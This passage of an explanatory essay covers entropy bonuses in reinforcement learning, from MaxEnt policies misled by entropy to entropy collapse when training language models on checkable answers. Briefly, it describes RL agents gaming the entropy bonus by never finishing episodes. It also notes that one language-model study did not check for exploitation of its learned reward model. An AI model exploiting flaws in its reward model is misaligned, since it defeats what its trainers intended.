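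*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the problem arises even in a one-step task. The agent has many actions. The first is known to give a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 on every try or −2 on every try, with equal probability. All the others are known to give slightly less than 1. An agent that will have more than six tries should take the second action immediately, because one try reveals its reward. If the reward is −2, the agent loses 3 compared with taking the first action and never tries the second again. If the reward is 2, it loses nothing. On average, this strategy loses 1.5 compared with an agent that knew the reward from the start.

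Soft Q-learning uses the average value of the unknown action, which is 0, so the most informative action looks like the worst one. The table compares soft Q-learning with two methods that take uncertainty into account. The middle column assumes 100 actions, rewards of 0.999 for the known alternatives and, for methods with a temperature, α = 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues report the losses in the last column.

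| Method | Probability of taking the unknown action on the first try | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 2 |
| K-learning | 0.991 | At most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | About 1 in 2.2 million | Grows with the number of actions |

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible version of the task at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each version is, and acts as if that version were true. Here it has an even chance of drawing the version where the unknown action gives 2. If it draws the other version, it takes the safe action and draws again next time.

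K-learning also weights actions exponentially, but it takes the exponential of each of an action's possible values before averaging. Soft Q-learning averages the values first, so the unknown action gets a weight of e⁰ = 1. Under K-learning with α = 0.1, the unknown action's weight is (e²⁰ + e⁻²⁰)/2, or about 243 million, compared with about 22,000 for the action known to give 1.

The same calculation made Levine's exact inference favor gambles dangerously. It is useful here because the agent is optimistic about something it can learn, so it stops favoring an action after a bad result. In Levine's problem, each gamble is a new draw, so taking it once doesn't improve the odds next time.

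For longer tasks, the practical version of K-learning adds a bonus to each action that is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has taken it in that state. An action taken 100 times gets a hundredth of the bonus of one taken once. Because this bonus also counts towards the value of earlier states, the agent will go through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. On the 20-step chain, it would keep returning to the furthest point it had reached and then try something new there.

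O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this on DeepSea, a grid version of the chain. At each step the agent drops one row and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right every time. Thompson sampling and K-learning continued to find the reward as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the tables of values with neural networks and showed the agent its position as an image. In a wider set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning did significantly worse on those designed to test exploration.

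They accept that entropy-based methods can do extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. This fits the results with the swimming snake, which earned a reward for speed in both directions from the start, so it didn't have to get through a long stretch without reward. Mei and colleagues make the same criticism of entropy as an exploration method. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), a later paper on the inference approach, cites O'Donoghue and colleagues.

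### Varied actions and varied places

The claim that entropy makes an agent "try more things" can also mean that it visits more states. State-visitation entropy measures this:

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. The MaxEnt objective doesn't contain this quantity. Mei and colleagues remark in a footnote that information theorists would normally use "entropy" for the spread over states and call the quantity in the MaxEnt objective an entropy *rate*.

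Either policy entropy or visitation entropy can be at its maximum while the other is zero. An agent that walks around a loop of ten rooms in a fixed order has zero policy entropy, but it spends equal time in each room, so its visitation entropy is log 10, the highest possible. An agent that stays in one room and presses ten useless buttons at random has a policy entropy of log 10 and a visitation entropy of zero.

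In the version of the 20-step chain where wrong choices don't end the episode, suppose the state records how many choices the agent has made and how many were correct. Choosing at random usually leads to about ten correct choices and almost never to 20. To spread its visits evenly, the agent has to favour whichever action it has taken more often so far. After h choices, of which k were correct, it should make the correct choice with probability (k + 1)/(h + 2). This policy is less random than the MaxEnt agent's, but it makes every total from 0 to 20 equally likely, so the agent gets all 20 right once in 21 episodes instead of once in a million.

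Haarnoja and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained their four-legged robot to run in any direction at temperatures of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. At lower temperatures, the reward for speed had more influence on the robot's behavior and it covered more of the training ground, though at 0.01 its runs went in fewer different directions. A robot whose motors all act at random doesn't get far, so extra action entropy can reduce the number of places it reaches.

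Visitation entropy doesn't measure how much the agent has left to learn either. An agent that maximizes it will keep returning to every corner of a building long after learning that the corners are empty. It makes the agent explore more usefully than action entropy does on the chain, but a designer who only wants the reward should still stop using it once the agent has found what is there.

### Removing entropy and replacing it

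In these experiments, the agent needed randomness to find a good policy but not to carry it out, so entropy was a temporary means. The snakes trained with soft Q-learning all ended up swimming forward, although nobody had switched entropy off. In the grid, the bonus decayed during training and every run still reached the better reward. The gains on Hopper and Walker2d remained when Ahmed and colleagues tested the policies without noise. The exponential convergence rate is lost when entropy is removed, but a designer doesn't need it once training is over.

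Other methods are much better than entropy for exploring across long stretches without reward. For choosing between options that already look promising, the noise in DDPG was a partial substitute for entropy, since most DDPG runs succeeded.

The experiments with Hopper and Walker2d show that a designer can smooth the objective without the bonus by setting the policy's randomness directly. Ahmed and colleagues suggest other methods that might smooth it without necessarily making the policy more random, such as smoothing the Q-function or using batch normalization, a standard way to rescale the signals inside a neural network. They didn't test whether these work as well.

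More recent experiments suggest the form of the policy can matter as much as the entropy term. Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of their algorithm on six simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Both versions handled entropy by adding noise. One drew its actions from a bell curve, and the other from a neural network that can produce more complicated distributions. The bell-curve version performed about as well as SAC, which also used a bell curve and a fixed temperature. The more flexible version beat every other method on nearly all the tasks. Since soft Q-learning also had a more flexible policy than DDPG, part of its advantage in the swimmer and maze tasks may have come from that flexibility.

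But flexibility and extra exploration don't always help. Chan and colleagues found that their more exploratory way of fitting a policy to the exponential target explored about as much as the alternative when actions were discrete, and that the two performed similarly on a set of standard benchmarks. They suspect that most of these benchmarks have one best action in each state, which leaves little for a more exploratory policy to find.

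Entropy bonuses require little computation, which is a good reason to keep using them even where better exploration methods exist. An entropy bonus adds one term to the training objective, whereas O'Donoghue and colleagues trained 20 neural networks for each agent to represent uncertainty, and they left open how to extend their methods to large, complex tasks. A designer may therefore choose entropy because it takes little computation and often works well enough. The designer would have no reason to keep it if accurate estimates of uncertainty took equally little computation and training went just as smoothly without entropy.

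## When reward and entropy conflict

Adding entropy to the reward can help training find a good policy, but the agent may still end up with a worse policy than it could have had. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies tasks that require precise actions at a few critical moments. A policy that acts precisely has low entropy, so the MaxEnt objective can favour a worse outcome in which the agent can act randomly.

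### A narrow target and a free choice

In their toy problem, the agent makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. If the first number is negative, the agent enters a precise branch, where a second number between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −20. If the first number is zero or positive, the agent enters a free branch, where every second number gives −1. The policy that maximizes return takes the precise branch and picks a second number between −0.1 and 0.1, for a reward of 1.

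A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 values the branches differently. Because the actions are continuous, each reward counts in proportion to the length of the interval that earns it:

V(precise) = log( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.609

V(free) = log( 2 e⁻¹ ) = −0.307

With a discount factor of 0.99, the soft Q-values at the start are −0.603 for the precise branch and −0.304 for the free branch, so the agent prefers the free branch. The precise branch has the lower value because hitting the target requires low entropy, not because the agent might miss, which would happen only about seven times in a billion. A uniform choice within the target has an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61 nats, while one over the whole range has log 2, or 0.69. The difference is log 10, about 2.30 nats, which outweighs the difference of 2 in reward.

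The exact MaxEnt-optimal policy takes the free branch 57% of the time and earns −0.15 on average. An agent that tossed a coin between the branches and then aimed properly would average 0. The result depends on the temperature:

| Temperature α | Soft value, precise branch | Soft value, free branch | Probability of the free branch | Average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 | −0.57 |
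| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 0.57 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.999 |

The preference reverses at α = 2/log 10, or about 0.87. (These figures follow the paper in not discounting the final reward. Discounting it moves the threshold to 0.86 and the 57% to 58%.)

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on this problem with SAC and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO learned to take the precise branch. SAC's policy settled in the middle of the wrong half, so nearly all its runs ended with −1. That is worse than the exact optimum, which still takes the precise branch 43% of the time. The shape of SAC's policy probably contributed, because its bell curve had to narrow to a standard deviation of 0.027 to stay inside the target. A curve that narrow has an entropy of about −2.2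 nats, which makes the precise branch even less attractive.

They also trained a second critic on the same experience, but without entropy in its targets. This critic correctly gave the precise branch the higher value, so SAC had collected enough data to determine which branch yielded more reward.

### How much return the optimum can lose

A low enough temperature fixes the toy problem. To see how low it must be in general, let R be a policy's expected discounted return and H its total discounted entropy. The MaxEnt-optimal policy π_α scores at least as well on the MaxEnt objective as the return-optimal policy π*:

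R(π*) + α H(π*) ≤ R(π_α) + α H(π_α)

Rearranging gives a limit on the lost return:

R(π*) − R(π_α) ≤ α [ H(π_α) − H(π*) ]

With n actions, the loss is therefore at most α log n/(1 − γ). *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) concludes from this bound that the loss is minor when the temperature α is small enough.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* gives a version of this bound that is tighter when several policies have the highest return. One can then compare π_α with the return-optimal policy closest to uniform. In the toy problem, that policy chooses evenly within the negative half and then evenly within the target. Its total entropy is log 2 + log 10, or about 3, nats lower than that of the uniform policy. At α = 1 the loss is therefore at most about 3, and the actual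 loss is 1.15.

The bound is loose at low temperatures. At α = 0.2 it allows a loss of 0.6, but the loss in the table is about 0.001. This fits the paper's result that, with finitely many states and actions, the loss eventually shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls.

How low the temperature must be to prevent the wrong choice depends on the task. If the free branch paid 0.9 instead of −1, a MaxEnt agent would prefer it at any temperature above 0.043, though each wrong choice would lose only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues show that at every positive temperature, some reward for the free branch produces the wrong preference. At α = 0.2, any reward between 0.54 and 1 is enough. With only this much entropy to gain, a single choice therefore can't lose much reward at a low temperature.

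Robots usually have several motors, however, and the entropies of their actions add up. Suppose a robot must hold each of eight joints within a tenth of its range. Compared with moving them all freely, it gives up 18.4 nats at that step, equivalent to 3.7 units of reward at α = 0.2. Narrower targets raise this figure. Continuous actions have no lowest possible entropy, so the entropy difference and the possible loss have no general upper limit.

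### Making the best MaxEnt policy arbitrarily bad

Zhang and colleagues turn the toy problem into a general construction, which they call an entropic bifurcation extension. It starts with any task that has continuous actions, and a state s where someone wants to mislead the agent:

1. In front of each state s′ that can follow s, they insert a new state. Actions at s now lead to the new states with the same probabilities as they used to lead to the old ones.
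2. At each new state, they divide the actions into two intervals. Any action in the first takes the agent on to s′, and any action in the second ends the episode.
3. They choose the lengths of the intervals and the reward for ending the episode.

If A₁ and A₂ are the lengths of the intervals and Q₁ and Q₂ the soft Q-values of continuing and stopping, the soft value of the new state is

V = α log( A₁ exp(Q₁/α) + A₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

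By changing the lengths and the final reward, they can set V to any number. This lets them control the agent's choice at s, because any policy π is MaxEnt-optimal there if the soft Q-values equal α log π(a|s) plus a constant. They work out which Q-values would produce the policy they want, then adjust the new states to match.

Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and the agent at s can move to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The builder puts a new state in front of the better one, where the interval of actions that continue is only 1/60,000 long and stopping is so bad that it adds nothing to V. The new state's soft value is 10 + ln(1/60,000) ≈ −1. The builder also puts a new state in front of the worse one, but with an interval of length 1, so the soft value there stays at 0. The MaxEnt agent now prefers the worse state, while an agent that maximizes return always chooses an action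 in the tiny interval and still gets 10.

The inserted step would delay later rewards and so discount them slightly more. A small reward for continuing offsets this, so the return-optimal policy keeps its value. According to the paper, repeating the construction at every state can make the MaxEnt-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task.

This result holds for the exact optimum, so slow learning and poor exploration don't cause it. More data or a larger network would only bring the agent closer to the bad policy.

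The theorem's construction changes an action's value through the state it leads to, so it can't separate actions that lead to the same state. If the worst policy always takes a single action, a MaxEnt-optimal policy can only approach it, because it always keeps some randomness. The theorem also proves that misleading tasks exist but doesn't show that they are common. In the example, the builder needed a target of one part in 60,000 to hide a difference of 10 in reward, and at α = 0.2 the target would have to be far smaller.

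### Vehicles, quadrotors and walking robots

Zhang and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by comparing SAC and PPO on six simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. SAC had a fixed temperature of 0.2 and PPO had no entropy bonus.

SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks: driving a vehicle along a curved track at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path, and controlling a four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC learned quickly in a simplified version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only overall thrust and pitch. But it always failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, while PPO could succeed.

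SAC's critic and a plain critic valued actions differently at states where these runs went wrong. In one such state, the vehicle was about to leave the track. SAC's critic gave high values to a broad range of actions, and SAC's policy steered the vehicle further off course. The plain critic gave high values only to a small range of actions that braked the vehicle and turned it back towards the track, and PPO had learned one of these. The quadrotor's plain critic likewise gave higher values to more thrust from one rotor, while SAC applied too little to keep the quadrotor in the air.

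SAC did better on the other three tasks. In Hopper, at one point during training, SAC's policy made the robot lean forward into a risky position, although the plain critic favoured more stable poses. From there the robot could reach higher rewards. In Obstacle2D, the agent had to reach a goal behind a wall. PPO moved to the front of the wall, where it earned a reward for getting closer, and its policy then became too deterministic to find a way around. SAC kept trying a wider range of actions and got past the wall. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm had to swing upright and balance, PPO again became too deterministic too early.

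These algorithms differ in more than entropy. SAC reuses old experience and relies on a learned Q-function, whereas PPO learns from recent experience and makes limited updates. PPO's failure at the wall also doesn't show how it would have done with a small entropy bonus.

The fixed temperature is another problem. A successful run in Obstacle2D scores about 500, far from the scale of the other tasks, so α = 0.2 sets a different trade-off between reward and entropy in each. For this reason, the original *Soft Actor-Critic* paper found reward scale to be the only setting that needed tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried SAC with automatic temperature tuning, which helped on some of the three difficult tasks but still didn't outperform PPO.

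PPO doesn't always beat SAC when precision matters. In *Mind Your Entropy*, SAC scored 9,336 on a simulated humanoid and PPO scored 6,869, even though that robot falls easily when its actions are too random. On Hopper they were about level, with SAC at 2,483 and PPO at 2,647.

### Leaving future entropy out

A better test of the explanation is to change only how SAC uses entropy. Zhang and colleagues did this with SAC-AdaEnt, a variant that trains a soft critic and a plain one side by side. For each state in an update, it samples several actions from the current policy and compares the two critics' values for them. If the two sets of values are similar enough, the policy learns from the soft critic as usual. Otherwise, it learns from the plain critic.

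The policy update still includes the entropy of the current step in both cases. The switch removes the influence of future entropy, which made the free branch attractive in the toy problem. Using plain Q-values in that problem at α = 1 would raise the probability of the precise branch from 43% to 88%.

The paper reports these average returns, with standard deviations. Higher is better, and soft Q-learning is included as a second MaxEnt algorithm.

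| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The switch improved both algorithms on the two tasks where SAC had struggled, which supports the claim that future entropy was part of the problem. But on Vehicle, the improvement to SAC was about as large as the variation between runs. Soft Q-learning with the switch still did far worse on Quadrotor than ordinary SAC, so most of its trouble there must have had another cause. Zhang and colleagues present AdaEnt as a check on their explanation and don't recommend it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the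 critics properly becomes unrealistic with many action dimensions.

Yu and colleagues had earlier made a simpler change, removing future entropy from SAC at every state. In one test, the agent moves along a chain of five positions and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end, where the episode stops. With α = 0.2, a nearly uniform policy earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, for a net gain of 0.09, so the agent does better by never finishing. SAC with this fixed temperature hardly ever reached the end, while the version without future entropy learned to reach it.

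A two-legged walking robot did the splits and stayed on the ground without moving forward, which avoided the penalty for falling and let it collect the entropy bonus until time ran out. The automatically adjusted temperature eventually made the bonus very small, but the policy still took a long time to recover.

Ordinary SAC was also much worse than the simpler version at pushing a box and at picking one up with a robot arm. Those tasks have no early ending to avoid, so prolonging the episode can't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus drew the agent away from the task, or that changes in the bonus made values harder to learn. On four standard locomotion tasks, including Hopper, the versions performed about equally well. Because the versions differed only in how they treated entropy, these results are better evidence about its effects than a comparison of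 SAC with PPO.

Later work offers different remedies. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) tried entropy in both the actor and the critic. It recommends entropy in the actor because this worked well across tasks and was easier to tune, but warns that the best choice depends on the task. *Mind Your Entropy* keeps future entropy but estimates it with a separate critic and sets a budget for the entropy of the whole run. The budget is smaller for the humanoid and Walker2d because random actions make those robots fall. The policy still maximizes reward and entropy together, so a smaller budget reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

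### Whether the agent was misled

Zhang and colleagues call the MaxEnt policy in the toy problem "incorrect" and the effect of entropy misleading. Their correction follows reward when reward and entropy disagree, so by the conflict test they treat entropy as a means. They also judge entropy by reward when it helps. On Hopper, the soft critic also favoured an action with a lower plain value, but they count this as a benefit because it led to a higher return.

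Their judgement presupposes that return is the goal. A designer who really valued having many acceptable actions could look at the toy problem and call the MaxEnt policy correct. At α = 1, a tenfold increase in the range of acceptable actions is worth 2.30 units of reward to this designer. The free branch offers that increase and its reward is only 2 lower, so it is the better choice, and PPO got the answer wrong. The theorem doesn't refute this view. It shows that the MaxEnt-optimal policy can be arbitrarily bad in return, but that policy is still the best possible for return plus entropy.

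This reply is consistent, but it commits the designer to valuing something rather odd. On the free branch, the agent can choose any number, but every choice leads to the same ending and the same reward of −1. Zhang and colleagues describe the real control problems similarly. Once a system can't recover, all its actions lead to similarly poor outcomes, and entropy is easy to collect. Most people who want a robot to keep its options open want it to still be able to do different things. A car sliding off the road can turn its wheels to any angle, but few would say that it has more options than a car on the track.

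The occupancy agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoided endings of this kind because death cut off all their future entropy. The toy problem lacks that protection because both branches end after the second choice. Someone who values lasting freedom of action could therefore want an agent to stay on the road, but the MaxEnt objective gives it a reason to stay only if it would lose more entropy later by leaving than it can collect on the way off.

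## Entropy bonuses in training language models

Entropy and precision are even harder to combine in a language model than in a robot with eight joints. At each step the model picks one token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 150,000, and it may do this thousands of times before it receives any reward. Many developers have dropped the standard entropy bonus for this kind of training, but they still monitor entropy closely and have invented other ways to keep it from falling too far.

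### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a math question with a known solution or a coding task with tests. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

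A popular algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to the same problem and compares them. Each response gets an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the algorithm needs some variation between responses.

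Researchers usually track this variation with token-level entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the tokens in the model's responses. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is log 150,000, or 11.9 nats, but real values are far lower because most contexts have only a few sensible continuations.

### Entropy collapse and the score

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while the score on test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in score.

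Researchers call this entropy collapse. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the responses to some problems became nearly identical. A model whose responses vary so little rarely finds a better approach by chance.

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the relation between the score R and the token-level entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

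The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, so the score rises by a each time this number drops by one. At zero entropy, exp(H) equals 1 and the score reaches its maximum, b − a. If a were 20 and b were 60, a model would score 27 at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 38 at 0.1 nats and at most 40.

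Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of models from the Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict scores over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. They got the same curve with three different training algorithms, but they add that other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with data from another policy, so the curve may not be universal.

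Rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on them, which raises the score and lowers entropy at the same time. So the curve doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement, although Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward. If losing entropy caused the improvement, preventing that loss would lower the score. When they kept entropy up, using methods described below, the scores improved. They also found no relationship between the level of entropy they imposed and performance.

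Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, separated entropy from performance more directly by rewarding responses by coin toss, regardless of whether the answer was correct. GRPO, like PPO, normally uses clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Under random rewards, the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, and on harder problems a run could end with low entropy and no improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which tested a smaller Qwen model, likewise found that average entropy didn't rise or fall consistently with reasoning performance.

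### Why entropy falls

For one family of policy-gradient methods, Cui and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much an update of size η changes the entropy in a given state:

change in H ≈ −η Cov( log π(a|s), A(s, a) )

The covariance is positive when the more probable tokens also have the higher advantages. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an update with η = 0.1 multiplies each probability by exp(ηA) and then rescales them to sum to 1. If the likely token has an advantage of 1 and the other has −1, entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.287 nats. If the advantages are swapped, entropy rises to 0.366 nats.

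In the experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was highest on easy problems, where the model's confidence was most often justified. Some of the fall in entropy therefore comes from ordinary learning, so a designer wouldn't want to prevent all of it.

A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step of one model, the average covariance was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) found a similar concentration in a different model over 50 steps. This suggests that a designer could slow the fall in entropy by changing only how training handles those tokens.

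### Why a uniform bonus often fails

The standard bonus raises entropy at every token. Cui and colleagues tried it with four coefficients. It had little effect at 0.0001 and 0.001, and entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the model did no better than the baselines. *STARE* (2026) also describes the bonus as highly sensitive to its coefficient, and adds that sampling at a higher temperature only delays entropy collapse.

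These experiments use only what Yu and colleagues call an entropy cost, so they test the common bonus and not the full MaxEnt objective.

In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem with entropy bonuses to language models' large vocabularies and long responses. A bonus that flattens the whole distribution moves probability to sensible alternative tokens, but also to a huge number that make no sense in context. Each nonsensical token gains very little probability, but together they can gain a lot.

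Suppose ten tokens are equally good and the other 149,990 are nonsense. Under the exponential rule, the total probability of nonsense is below 1 in 10,000 only if each nonsense token's value is lower than a good token's by at least 18.8 times the temperature α. For an agent with five good actions and five bad ones, 9.2 times is enough. With the same gap in value, the large vocabulary therefore requires a temperature about half as high to keep the probability of a bad choice equally low.

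Even a small leak adds up over a long response. If the model leaves sensible text with probability ε at each token and can't recover, a response of T tokens stays sensible with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 1/10,000:

| Length of response (tokens) | Chance of leaving sensible text |
|---|---|
| 512 | 5% |
| 4,096 | 34% |
| 8,192 | 56% |

Huang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on response length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the same small coefficients helped at a limit of 32 tokens, but even the smallest did not help at 512. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered Countdown accuracy by 30 percentage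 points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

This pattern fits the explanation, but it is indirect evidence. The formula probably overstates the damage, because a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that self-checking and error correction tend to occur when entropy is high. The bonus also doesn't always hurt when long responses are allowed. A 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens scored 73.66% on MATH with the bonus and 73.52% without it.

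### More selective ways to keep entropy up

*DAPO* loosens the clipping by raising the limit on how much a token's probability can grow in one round of updates from about 20% to 28%, a change it calls Clip-Higher. Under the usual limit, a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. A token at 0.9 is effectively free to grow, because 1.2 times 0.9 is already more than 1. The usual limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens, including those that might begin a new approach. With the higher limit, a token growing as fast as allowed would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22.

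The recipe keeps the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let training push the probability of some tokens to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast between the two limits.

On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, adding Clip-Higher raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 36 to 38. The full DAPO recipe raised it from 30 to 50, so most of the gain came from other changes, such as discarding problems whose responses were all correct or all wrong. DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. DAPO has no entropy bonus. It also omits the KL penalty that Korbak and colleagues interpret as Bayesian inference, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

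Cui and colleagues propose two methods that act directly on high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov picks a random 0.02% of tokens from those with unusually high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The table shows the averages they report over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
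|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-Higher also raised entropy in these runs, but training later became unstable and scores fell. The covariance methods have limits too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, recommends Clip-Cov over a global bonus but records a run in which response length still collapsed. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, so keeping entropy up wasn't enough to keep accuracy steady.

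Other methods add entropy only where it might be useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* found that words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", have higher entropy than others. It adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage, so that training gives more weight to uncertain points. The term is treated as a constant, so training does not directly push entropy up. *PAEC* (2026) selects the positions most likely to affect later reasoning and applies a penalty only when entropy there falls below an initial reference level, so the penalty does not encourage more randomness above that level.

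Huang and colleagues' trust region entropy (TRE) restricts the bonus to plausible tokens. TRE-K uses the two most likely tokens, and TRE-P uses the smallest set with a total probability of at least 99%. Both rescale the probabilities within the set and reward the entropy of the result, so moving probability to the nonsensical tail doesn't increase the bonus. When one token has at least 99% of the probability, the TRE-P set contains only that token and the bonus is zero.

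Huang and colleagues also compared several methods with a plain bonus at a coefficient of 0.001. The table gives each method's difference in accuracy from the plain bonus, in percentage points.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model | MATH, 7B model | Countdown, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | +0.40 | +0.92 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Updates only at the 20% of tokens with highest entropy | +0.52 | −0.38 | −0.07 | +0.34 |
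| KL-Cov | +1.59 | +3.30 | +0.13 | +0.80 |
| TRE-K | +1.62 | +3.08 | +0.63 | +2.16 |
| TRE-P | +1.64 | +3.76 | +0.61 | +2.70 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank methods with confidence. The settings also complicate the comparison. The KL-Cov runs penalized 20% of tokens, at least 100 times the share Cui and colleagues used. TRE scales up its bonus to match the range of entropy over the whole vocabulary, which multiplies the bonus by 17 when the set has two tokens. So with the same coefficient of 0.001, TRE-K's bonus pushes much harder within its set than the plain bonus does.

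On a third task, producing helpful and harmless replies, TRE-P raised the smaller model's average reward from 3.24 to 3.88, while the plain entropy bonus lowered it slightly. But Huang and colleagues trained and tested with the same learned reward model, and they do not discuss whether the language model exploited flaws in that reward model.

### Entropy as something to steer

Cui and colleagues' results show that extra entropy improved training and that the benefit remained when the finished model stopped sampling. On four of their seven benchmarks, they evaluated the model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the methods that kept entropy higher during training, beat GRPO on all four, for both sizes of model. For a user who wants one good answer, this makes entropy a temporary means.

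The entropy bonus also does badly on the substitution test, since several replacements match or beat it and DAPO reached 50 on AIME without it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research, points to strong results both with and without explicit entropy bonuses, and concludes that the bonus's importance depends heavily on context.

When entropy and performance conflict, developers prioritize performance. The first version of DAPO's loss gave every response equal weight, which did too little to discourage long responses full of gibberish and repetition. Entropy rose, and the developers called the increase unhealthy and changed the loss. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers who minimized entropy and reported better reasoning. *PEAR* (2025) uses entropy as a control signal to shorten reasoning while preserving accuracy.

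*Scaling Up RL* (2025) sets a target level of entropy and applies the bonus only when needed to maintain it, because a fixed coefficient is "notoriously brittle". The target needs careful calibration, and Cui and colleagues say that the best level of entropy remains an open question. That question makes sense only if the best level is judged by something other than entropy, such as the score.

### When the finished model needs variety

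Some users can check several answers and keep one that works, as when a programmer runs tests on ten versions of a function. The usual measure of success in such cases is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample for a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of solving each problem on a given try. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 has risen from 20% to 60%, but pass@16 has fallen from 97% to 60%.

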